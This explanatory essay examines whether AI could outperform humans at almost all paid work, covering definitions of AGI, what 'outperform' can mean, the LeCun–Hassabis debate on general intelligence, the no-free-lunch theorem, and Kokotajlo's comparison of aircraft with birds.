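# Whether AI could outperform humans at almost all economically valuable tasks

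## What the claim says and how the argument for it runs

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the claim that AI systems could one day outperform people at almost all economically valuable tasks. An economically valuable task is physical or mental work that somebody pays a person to do, such as washing dishes in a restaurant or drafting a contract. Researchers use versions of the claim to describe what they are trying to build, to estimate in surveys when it might happen, and to reason about wages and unemployment. The argument for the claim rests partly on how capable a single system might become and partly on how many copies of it could run. A company can run more copies by buying more computers, so AI might produce more than people do even if it were wasteful at each task.

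### Defining machine intelligence by paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test", in which it has to be able to do people's jobs. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013), he softened this test to require only that we have the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone does so. Part of his reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

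MIRI suggested running the test by listing the economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and seeing how machines score. MIRI conceded that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. The natural reading of "humans" in the claim is therefore the people who do each task for a living, such as accountants for accounting and roofers for roofing. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) took roughly this approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rank AI systems by percentile among adults who already have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

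The best-known wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is weaker than "almost all", since 51 tasks in 100 would satisfy it. Morris and colleagues like the definition because it focuses on what a system can do rather than how it works, and because it gives a standard to measure against. But they object that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, which law, ethics or custom may prevent. They would count the potential to do the work instead. Nilsson came to the same view, and it is the better reading for a claim about what AI *could* do.

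Nobody has turned the Charter's phrase into an agreed threshold. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no such formal claim. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Calling the present the AGI era would not settle whether AI outperforms people at most paid work, which depends on evidence and remains an open question.

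### Three meanings of "outperform"

Suppose a firm employs twenty clerks at $30 an hour to check suppliers' invoices against the matching orders. Each clerk checks ten invoices an hour, six hours a day. Three AI systems are available.

| | Correct, per 100 invoices | Cost per invoice | Invoices per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty clerks | 98 | $3.00 | 1,200 |
| Careful system | 99.5 | $5.00 | 500 |
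| Cheap system | 98 | $1.00 | 500 |
| Large system | 98 | $4.00 | 10,000 |

Each system outperforms the clerks in exactly one sense. The careful system does better work but costs more. The cheap system does equally good work at a third of the cost, but its owner has hardware for only 500 invoices a day. The large system is no more accurate than the clerks and costs a third more per invoice, but it processes more than eight times as many. A firm with 1,200 invoices a day has no reason to buy it, though one with 10,000 a day, in a town with no more clerks to hire, might well pay the $40,000.

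Better quality, lower cost for equal quality and greater total output are therefore separate achievements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The distinction comes up often in writing about human-level AI. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page from the forecasting research project AI Impacts, asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. It might, if the concern is what such a machine could do in the world, but to replace workers it would have to be about as cheap as a human. The definition in the best-known expert surveys requires machines to do tasks both "better and more cheaply than human workers", which rules out all three of the systems above.

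Performance is harder to compare when AI does slightly worse work for much less money. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser while giving slightly worse, very cheap haircuts. In the invoice office, suppose a fourth system gets 95 in 100 invoices right and costs 20 cents per invoice. If each mistake costs the firm $50 to fix, the full cost per invoice is $4.00 for a clerk ($3.00 plus 2% of $50) and $2.70 for the machine (20 cents plus 5% of $50). If each mistake costs $200, a clerk costs $7.00 and the machine $10.20. The two cost the same when a mistake costs about $93. So whether the same machine "outperforms" the same clerks can depend on the buyer's circumstances.

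The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition matters especially for total output, because human time still limits output if a person must review each piece of the system's work. Business Standard reads the definition as having two parts, wide capability and the ability to work without a person directing every action. Suppose a person must spend one minute reviewing each invoice that the large system has checked. One reviewer gets through 360 in a six-hour day, so reviewing 10,000 in a day takes 28 people. That is more than the firm employed as clerks, though each reviewer handles far more invoices than a clerk did.

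### What "almost all" leaves open

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task and a gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, of $1,000 million. Workers receive $600 million of that in wages, and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive the other $400 million. AI outperforms people at 90 of the tasks. These are the worse-paid ones, which bring workers $360 million in wages and account for $500 million of GDP. AI then leads at 90% of tasks by count, which sounds like "almost all", but at only 60% weighted by wages and 50% weighted by share of GDP.

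Counting each task once is the easiest method in practice, because ready-made lists exist. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge AI on more than 3,000 tasks drawn from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. But a plain count gives a rare, badly paid task the same weight as a common, lucrative one. It also depends on how finely the list divides the work, since a task split into five entries counts five times. Weighting tasks by wages or share of GDP avoids these problems, but those weights change with prices. If AI makes a task very cheap, that task's share of the economy can shrink as a result.

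The list of tasks also changes over time. Goldfeder and colleagues call OpenAI's definition impossible to assess, because an evaluator would have to test systems on an ever-growing set of tasks. That seems too strong. Statisticians measure price changes with a basket of goods that they revise periodically, and a dated list of tasks would work the same way, as long as evaluators report the date with each result.

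AI Impacts gives a good reason to say "almost all" tasks rather than "all". If a small group of diners insists on human waiters, AI cannot entirely take over waiting tables, but this makes very little difference. A claim about all tasks would fail because of such cases.

Nilsson clearly meant to include physical work. The lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) list jobs including roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide alongside computer programmer and paralegal. Later authors mostly leave physical work out. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of *non-physical* work at an expert level, including months-long projects. The Charter contains no such limit, and "economically valuable work" ordinarily includes roofing. Morris and colleagues suspect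 that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021, but they are inferring this from a staffing decision made three years after the Charter. Mertens and colleagues tested only text-based tasks, so even a perfect score on them would leave the physical part of the claim untested.

### Efficiency, training, inference and compute

Efficiency is useful output per unit of a resource, so a comparison of efficiency has to specify the resource. A clerk who checks ten invoices an hour for $30 has an efficiency of ten invoices per hour, or one invoice per $3. A machine might check an invoice in twenty seconds but use three times as much energy on it as the clerk does. It would then be more efficient in time and less efficient in energy. Learners also use data, and sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level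 of skill.

Current AI systems use resources at two stages, training and inference. Training is done once to produce a model. A computer program works through a large body of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is each later use of the finished model, such as checking one invoice. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Any figure for money or energy per task therefore depends on whether it includes a share of what training used and, if so, how many tasks the owner divides that total among.

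A general-purpose system is one trained AI system that people use for many kinds of task. A specialised system is designed or trained for a narrow range of tasks. A system's breadth is the range of tasks it can do to a useful standard. Morris and colleagues put breadth and performance on separate axes, because a system can excel at one task or be mediocre at many.

### The argument in four steps

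No single author sets out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several authors, some of whom would reject the conclusion or have no interest in it.

1. Human cognition is fitted to a limited range of tasks.
2. A system that covers many tasks may spend more of some resource on each task than a specialist would.
3. People can add resources, and they can copy a trained model without training it again.
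4. AI's total output can therefore exceed human output, even if AI's efficiency is lower.

The clearest source for premise 1 is Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world and that we overlook how much lies outside our range. Others, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, dispute this. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, who is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. The premise removes a reason for treating human performance as a ceiling. But paid work consists of things people can already do well enough for someone to pay them, so the tasks in question come largely from inside the human range. The tasks that human specialisation makes easiest for AI to win are ones that few people are paid to do.

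Goldfeder and colleagues also give a simple argument for premise 2. If a fixed amount of energy E is divided evenly among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows without limit. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore beat one that tries to cover everything. This is hard to fault as a point about all possible tasks, but paid work is a finite list, so n stops growing and E/n stays above zero. The even division also assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another, yet they grant that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. Finally, the argument treats E as fixed, when more energy could be added.

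Premise 3 is that E is not fixed. MIRI imagines a bundle of narrow programs that could improve in many domains at once if given much more hardware. Companies are acting on something like this idea. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and pushing to build data centres around the world. Trained models also have a property called replicability. A model is a set of numbers in a file, so an owner with enough computers can run it on a thousand of them without repeating the training, whereas a firm that wants a thousand more clerks has to find and train a thousand people.

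The step to (4) is arithmetic. Total output is efficiency multiplied by the quantity of the resource. Write e for efficiency and R for the resource, with subscripts A for AI and H for humans. AI produces more when

e_A × R_A > e_H × R_H, or equivalently R_A / R_H > e_H / e_A.

If an AI system uses five times as much energy as a person to check each invoice, AI will check more invoices than people do once it gets more than five times the energy that goes into human invoice-checking. The usual comparison is with aircraft, which carry loads no bird could lift, however much fuel they burn.

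The inequality supports only one of the three meanings of "outperform", greater total output. It gives no reason to expect better or cheaper work. It also depends on the system being able to do the task to a useful standard, since a thousand copies of a system that cannot read handwriting still cannot read a handwritten invoice. Nor does a large total establish a lead at almost all tasks, because AI could produce enormous output in a few kinds of work and none in the rest. The original claim follows only if the inequality holds for nearly every task on the list and there is enough of the resource for all of them.

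### Two readings of premise 2

"More than a specialist would" could mean that AI spends more per task than the humans who do that task for a living, or that a general-purpose AI system spends more than a specialised one.

A general-purpose AI system can be cheaper than a human worker without being cheaper than a purpose-built machine, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a general-purpose system checks invoices for $1.00 each, a purpose-built checker does it for $0.05, and a clerk does it for $3.00. The general system costs less than the clerk but more than the purpose-built checker. Now suppose the general system costs $4.00 per invoice and the purpose-built checker costs $5.00 because it has few customers to share its development costs. The general system is now the cheaper machine, but the clerk still costs less than either.

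The comparison with people creates the difficulty for the claim, because it makes AI the less efficient producer and the argument must then rely on premise 3 to make up the difference through volume. If general-purpose AI loses only to specialised AI, the claim about humans may be no weaker. OpenAI's definition refers to "systems", and a large enough collection of specialised ones might meet it. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to build the strongest specialised systems and combine them where necessary. Their evidence compares machines with other machines, and they expect specialised AI to surpass people.

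To test the comparison with people, researchers need to measure the energy, money or time that a person and a machine each use to finish the same task to the same standard. They also need to decide whether to count the machine's training and the person's schooling. To test the comparison between machines, they need to try a general-purpose and a specialised system on the same task, ideally with equal training budgets. The success of AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is evidence about the comparison between machines, but not about whether a general-purpose system uses more resources than a clerk.

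## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

Premise 1 is that human cognition is fitted to a limited range of tasks. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that we think of ourselves as general but "it's simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later LeCun and three co-authors published a longer version of his case, the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that supplies premise 1. Much of the dispute is about the word "general", but the rest is about what human minds do well, which affects which paid tasks machines are likely to do better than people.

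### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues give two reasons why people call human intelligence general. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as walk, plan, handle objects and think abstractly. People can also train for seemingly any occupation, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They argue that both reasons are circular, because we decide which abilities count by looking at what humans do, and then find that humans have them.

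They extend their evolutionary argument from existing skills to learning. They argue that people are very good at learning whatever helped their ancestors survive and much worse at learning things far from it, so even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said on the podcast that this is because people lack the memory to search through possible moves. If each position allows about thirty moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. A computer can work through all of them, while a person has to pick a few that look promising.

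The paper also argues that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. LeCun had made this point before, in a talk that Columbia Engineering reported, when he said that we can only think of problems we are able to imagine. People cannot easily test this on themselves, but they do find some of their blind spots indirectly. They learned how weak their chess was by building machines that beat them, and learned about echolocation by studying animals that use it.

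### Moravec's paradox

Human ability is also very uneven across tasks. Tasks people find hard, such as chess, proved fairly easy for computers, while tasks people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, proved very hard. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, described how AI researchers found that reasoning was easier to automate than perception and movement. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms, but the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Moravec's university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if a person typed in the moves. Machines that could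 find and move the pieces were still complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He wrote that in an absolute sense "we're not very good at it", but that until recently there was no competition to compare us with.

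Moravec also estimated roughly that an average computer of 1991 was about a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and about a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Measured against that computer, people are a million million times better at perception than at arithmetic. The perception figure is uncertain because Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the retina and extrapolated to the whole brain. Even if both of his factors are a thousand times too large, people would still be a million times better at perception than at arithmetic.

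The evolutionary explanation is less certain than the pattern itself. Moravec said only that the pattern was "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms", and there is at least one other possible explanation. Whatever humans evolved to do, chess might be easier to program than kitchen work simply because its rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. Kitchen work has no set rules, and most of what is in a kitchen is out of sight in cupboards.

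### Hassabis's reply and LeCun's rejoinder

Hassabis objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could *in principle* learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data and put to many uses) as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation that can be written as a list of steps.

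As evidence, Hassabis pointed to what humans have invented with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The Decoder quotes him as finding it amazing that they could invent chess and the rest of modern civilisation, "from science to 747s". Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has limited memory and limited time for each move, but Hassabis does not think this diminishes the achievement.

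Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second. A person with enough paper could "in principle" carry out the same steps by hand, but at one position a minute, a single second of the program's work would take a million minutes, or nearly two years without sleep. Moravec gives a real example. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, which he published in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Shanks had the general ability that Hassabis describes, but he was too slow to be employed to calculate a billion digits.

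Goldfeder and colleagues, who take LeCun's side, doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They say it would matter little if brains were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

A simple count confirms this. Suppose someone approves or refuses a loan based on 100 yes-or-no facts about the applicant. The facts can combine in 2^100 ways, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a completely arbitrary rule needs a separate decision for each combination. Neither a brain nor a computer could store such a rule, so by this standard every finite system is specialised, including every future AI system. The count therefore gives no reason to think that machines are less specialised than people. Nearly all of these rules are also useless, since they would approve one applicant and refuse another who earned a dollar more. Chess is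 better evidence for premise 1, because machines have beaten people who tried hard at the same task.

Hassabis's historical evidence also has a weakness. Moravec thought that people with stone-age minds had kept up with modern life only "after a fashion", and through social inventions: division of labour, schooling, written records and eventually machines. Many specialists with drawings and calculators designed the 747, so it shows what a society can do, which is not quite the same as what one brain can learn. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and argues that human general intelligence is not a property of computational architecture alone. If so, Hassabis cannot infer it from the brain's architecture, however flexible that is.

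For paid work, though, AI should be compared with people using their tools. An accountant is a million times slower than a computer at arithmetic, but her employer loses nothing by this because she has a spreadsheet. To outperform accountants, an AI system has to do better than an accountant with a spreadsheet.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Both sides of the exchange refer to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result. Hassabis concedes that it matters in practice, while Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that a truly general AI is infeasible. Wolpert and Macready (1997) presented the version for search problems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

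They consider a finite set of options, each of which has a value from a finite set of possible values. A "problem", f, is one particular assignment of values to options. A search algorithm inspects the options one at a time, never inspects the same one twice, and may use what it has seen so far to choose the next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of inspections m, the theorem is:

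Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is a particular sequence of values, such as "low, high, high", and P is the probability that the algorithm's first m inspections return exactly that sequence. The sum runs over every possible problem. Across all problems, then, each sequence comes up equally often for every algorithm, so any score that depends only on the values returned has the same average for all algorithms, even one that picks at random.

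A small case is easy to check by hand. Each of three numbered boxes either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible problems. A player opens two boxes and keeps any coins. All three strategies below open box 1 first.

- *Fixed* always opens box 2 next.
- *Cluster* opens box 2 if box 1 held a coin, and otherwise skips to box 3.
- *Reverse* skips to box 3 if box 1 held a coin, and otherwise opens box 2.

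| Boxes with coins | Fixed | Cluster | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

Each strategy collects eight coins in total, an average of one per problem. A cleverer strategy would do no better, because when all eight arrangements are equally likely, the contents of box 1 give no information about the other two boxes.

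Now suppose that coins tend to lie together, so the middle box is never the only full one or the only empty one. That removes the rows "2" and "1 and 3". Over the remaining six arrangements, Cluster collects seven coins, Fixed six and Reverse five. Cluster does best because it moves away from empty boxes and stays near full ones, which works well when neighbouring boxes tend to be alike.

The theorem therefore does not settle whether human intelligence, or any other kind, is general in a useful sense. It averages over all possible problems with equal weight, and Wolpert and Macready write that the problems practitioners face are certainly not distributed that way. If all problems were equally likely, choosing the algorithm that did worst in testing would work as well as choosing the best, according to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, which summarises a later paper by Wolpert.

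Wolpert and Macready add, however, that structure in the problems helps only if the algorithm reflects it. They describe performance as a matter of how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it meets. The clustered boxes have plenty of structure, but Reverse does worse on them than it did before.

A learner could still be both specialised and broad. Many real problems share features: objects stay where people put them, causes come before effects, and similar cases usually have similar answers. A brain fitted to these regularities could cope with many tasks that its owner's ancestors never faced, which may be how the descendants of hunter-gatherers came to build aircraft. How much structure roofing, bookkeeping and contract law share is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

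The theorem counts only inspections, not energy, money or time. Goldfeder and colleagues present their point about dividing a fixed amount of energy among endless tasks as another way to frame the theorem, but it is a separate argument that needs its own justification. Their recommendation that AI should specialise needs evidence from actual systems.

### Two definitions of intelligence

The word "general" causes less trouble once somebody says what they are measuring. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter call this universal intelligence and write it as a weighted sum:

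Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent performs in that environment on average. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

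Legg and Hutter's weights do not treat all problems as equally likely, so some agents can score higher than others despite the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. That would be a fair criticism if Υ were a target that systems had to reach, but it is a scale, and a system can have a low score on it. The better objection is the practical one that there is no general method for calculating K. Legg and Hutter accepted that they had not produced a usable test.

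François Chollet, another AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure learning instead. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is close to sample efficiency. His measure covers some range of tasks and allows for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far new situations differ from old ones.

Suppose a clerk learns to check invoices with 98% accuracy after seeing 500 of them, and a machine needs a million to reach the same accuracy. Legg and Hutter's measure gives them the same score on invoice-checking because they now perform equally well. Chollet's measure scores the clerk much higher, although part of her advantage disappears once a researcher accounts for her already being able to read and knowing what a price was.

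Neither definition makes humans fully general. Legg and Hutter thought human intelligence "far too limited" to build a definition around, and Chollet calls it general only "in a limited sense". LeCun's view is closer to Chollet's. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he sees real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, and his paper with Goldfeder proposes the speed of learning new tasks as the measure.

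An employer mostly pays for performance. If the machine in the example checks invoices as well as the clerk and costs less to run, the firm has little reason to care that it learned slowly. Fast learning becomes valuable when the work keeps changing, or when there are only a few hundred examples to learn from, as with one company's peculiar filing system. So AI could outperform people at many paid tasks that rarely change and still be less intelligent than they are by Chollet's definition.

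### What premise 1 adds to the claim about paid work

Paid work consists mostly of tasks people can do, because for most of history employers could hire only people. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, and people can do 100 of them well enough to be paid for it. An AI system that does all of the other 900 and beats people at 20 of the 100 leads at 92% of possible tasks but only 20% of paid ones. The paper mostly offers evidence that humans can handle only a tiny part of the space of problems. Even if that evidence is entirely correct, it could be of little use in judging whether AI will outperform people at paid work.

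Human specialisation should protect workers in some occupations from automation. A roofer or a home health aide relies all day on sight, balance and touch, the abilities Moravec thought evolution had made most efficient. Matching those workers is a much harder engineering problem than beating Carlsen at chess. But Moravec did not expect the protection to last. He predicted in 1991 that computer hardware would match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence within fifty years.

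Other valuable tasks expose the limits of human intelligence. People can do bookkeeping, statistics and legal drafting, but only after years of schooling, and if Moravec is right, they do this work with parts of the brain that are poorly organised for it. Goldfeder and colleagues add that people have stable biases that make them prone to errors in tasks such as statistical inference. Employers often pay well for these skills because most people find them hard to acquire. Suppose workers earn a total of $200 million a year from 60 physical tasks and $400 million from 40 mental tasks. AI that outperforms people only at the mental tasks leads at 40% of tasks by count but 67% by wages. Real wages don't divide this neatly, since plenty of physical work is well paid, but Moravec's paradox gives some reason to expect that the tasks at which AI first outperforms people will include highly paid ones.

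LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised and Hassabis's view that it is general both leave room for AI to outperform people. Hassabis says that AI foundation models, like human brains, are approximate Turing machines, so if generality in principle means that a person could learn any job, AI could too.

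## What aircraft and birds show about efficiency and performance

Premises 2 and 3 rely on the idea that scale can make up for inefficiency, and aircraft are the usual precedent for it. But AI researchers first compared their machines with aircraft to argue that AI need not imitate people.

### Early uses of the comparison

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), wanted AI researchers to stop treating the Turing test as a goal. They pointed out that for centuries people thought of artificial flight as making a machine that flew like a bird. Inventors attached beaks to their machines and tried to make flapping wings, and around 1900 somebody patented a flying suit with feathers. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible at the time, because nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered, but that progress came when engineers gave up imitation and worked on clearly defined problems.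 The Wright brothers worked on power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering one at a time, and their machine did not fly like a bird.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their widely used AI textbook, remarking that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described today's language models as "ghosts" rather than animals. According to Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he suggested in October 2025 that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

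Hayes and Ford expected mixed results, and did not claim that a machine can make up for poor efficiency by being bigger. They wrote that artificial flight "both transcends and lags far behind natural flight". Aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used flight to argue that the human brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence about how hard it will be to build transformative AI, meaning AI with enormous effects on the world. He was replying to people who thought these features of the brain meant that such AI must be far away.

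He compares a debate about AI with an imaginary debate about flight in the late 1800s. The optimist about AI says that brains are giant neural networks, so a network's size and training time matter most. Human-level AI should follow within a few years of training a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime. The sceptic replies that brains seem to learn from less data than artificial networks, and nobody knows why. The optimist about flight says that the engine's power and weight matter most, so a flying machine should follow soon after engines match bird muscle in power per kilogram. The sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds soar for long distances without flapping, or how they steer without crashing. That was largely true, but people built aeroplanes anyway.

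Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key to flight before he had any data. He then found that the ratio for the Wright Flyer's engine was close to that of bird muscle, and had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for other engines. Engines' ratios improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

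Nanjajjar could not find figures for many early engines, and for most of the steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive. If the engine was half of that weight, its real ratio was twice the one on the graph. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo argues that errors of about a factor of two would not change the overall picture, which seems fair. A more serious problem is that the evidence comes from only one invention. Many other things were improving in the same decades, and a graph of engines cannot show which of them determined the date of the invention.

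An aircraft can fly with an engine that has a much lower power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, but the *Gossamer Albatross*, a pedal-powered aircraft, crossed the English Channel. The better an aircraft's design, the less powerful its engine needs to be.

This fits Kokotajlo's broader claim that extra power makes the design problem easier. He argues that more designs work with stronger engines, so inventors need fewer insights to find one. Some designs would still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have even with an engine a hundred times stronger. He expects the same pattern with larger neural networks and longer training. However, his example of a crude but workable craft contained an error. He imagined rotors on a frame with a low centre of gravity to keep it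 steady, and later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity does not have that effect. He stands by the general claim, but his mistake illustrates that power did not solve the problem of control.

### Why evolution's designs are poor evidence

Kokotajlo then asks what human brains would look like if AI turned out to be easy, in the sense that a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. He gives five reasons why evolution would still have produced the brains we have.

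- Evolved creatures are usually complicated and hard to understand, even where a simple design would work. Engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight.
- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be harder to give birth to. Evolution does better to get the same abilities from a smaller brain.
- Ten times more learning would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten. Inborn instincts are safer.
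- Evolution already tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever refinements cost it little extra.
- An animal with a capable but blank brain might not want to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may exist to give animals the right motives rather than to make them clever.

If a complex, efficient brain is about equally likely whether AI is easy or hard to build, then seeing one is only weak evidence about which is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a simple oversized network would be enough. She is 95% sure that brains would still be complex and efficient if it were enough, and certain that they would be if it were not. Learning that brains are complex and efficient should lower her estimate from 40% to about 39%.

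Kokotajlo criticizes arguments that transformative AI is far off because the brain has some important property X that nobody can build. He says such an argument must also show that X is probably necessary for transformative AI, and that X will probably remain hard to build even after the networks are large enough and trained for long enough. In the case of flight, he thinks energy efficiency failed as an objection because aircraft did not need much of it, and steering failed because inventors worked it out fairly quickly, even though it was necessary.

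### The objection from data efficiency

People learn from far less data than neural networks do. Kokotajlo thinks we can't conclude that AI is far from transformative just because a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled. A bird as wasteful as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, but aeroplanes work fine.

He then gives a stronger version of the objection, inspired by an argument from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Some useful tasks, such as call-centre work and truck driving, come with plenty of data, but others, such as managing a corporation, leading an army or designing a new chip, do not. By the time a slow learner had enough experience at one of these, its skills might be out of date, or it might have made many damaging mistakes. So data efficiency is probably necessary for such tasks.

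AI that learns as efficiently as people may also stay hard to build. Researchers have been trying for decades without success. Larger networks do learn from less data, but on the current trend they might still need more than people do, even after growing by several orders of magnitude. Searching for a better design by trial and error, as evolution did, might take far too much compute. And nothing suggests that efficient learning requires a brain-sized network, so if researchers can't make small networks learn efficiently, they may not be able to do it with large ones either.

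Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not find it persuasive. He made up its claims as things that would convince him if true. He had not checked them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about energy efficiency or steering and been wrong.

The objection has less force against AI doing paid work than against transformative AI. AI that learns slowly could still outperform people at many economically valuable tasks, such as call-centre work and truck driving, if it has plenty of examples. But "almost all" tasks would include many where examples are scarce, and for those a forecaster still needs a reason to think AI will learn from few examples or can do without them.

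Kokotajlo writes of the flight case that "I do think it is evidence, but it is weak evidence", and would like somebody to study other inventions that have an obvious counterpart in nature. If flight turned out to be typical, he would consider that strong evidence that transformative AI is near. One reader of his essay offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Fusion sustains itself in stars, and engineers know it needs high temperature and pressure, but they have spent decades trying to build a working power station. Stars are not living things, so this is not quite the kind of case Kokotajlo asked for, but it does show that engineers can know which variables matter and still have most of the work left to do.

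### Measuring the energy efficiency of flight

People can measure whether aircraft really are less efficient than birds. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines on two metrics. The first is the distance a flyer covers per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). The second is that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). For example, a 2 kg machine that flies 3 metres on one joule scores 6 kg·m/J.

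In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, Fernandez (2020) took an average ground speed of 12 metres per second from one study and used another to estimate that a flying albatross uses about 0.050 kilojoules per second (50 watts). Dividing speed by power gives 240 m/kJ. Multiplying that by an albatross's mass, which ranges from 5.9 to 12.7 kg, gives 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J.

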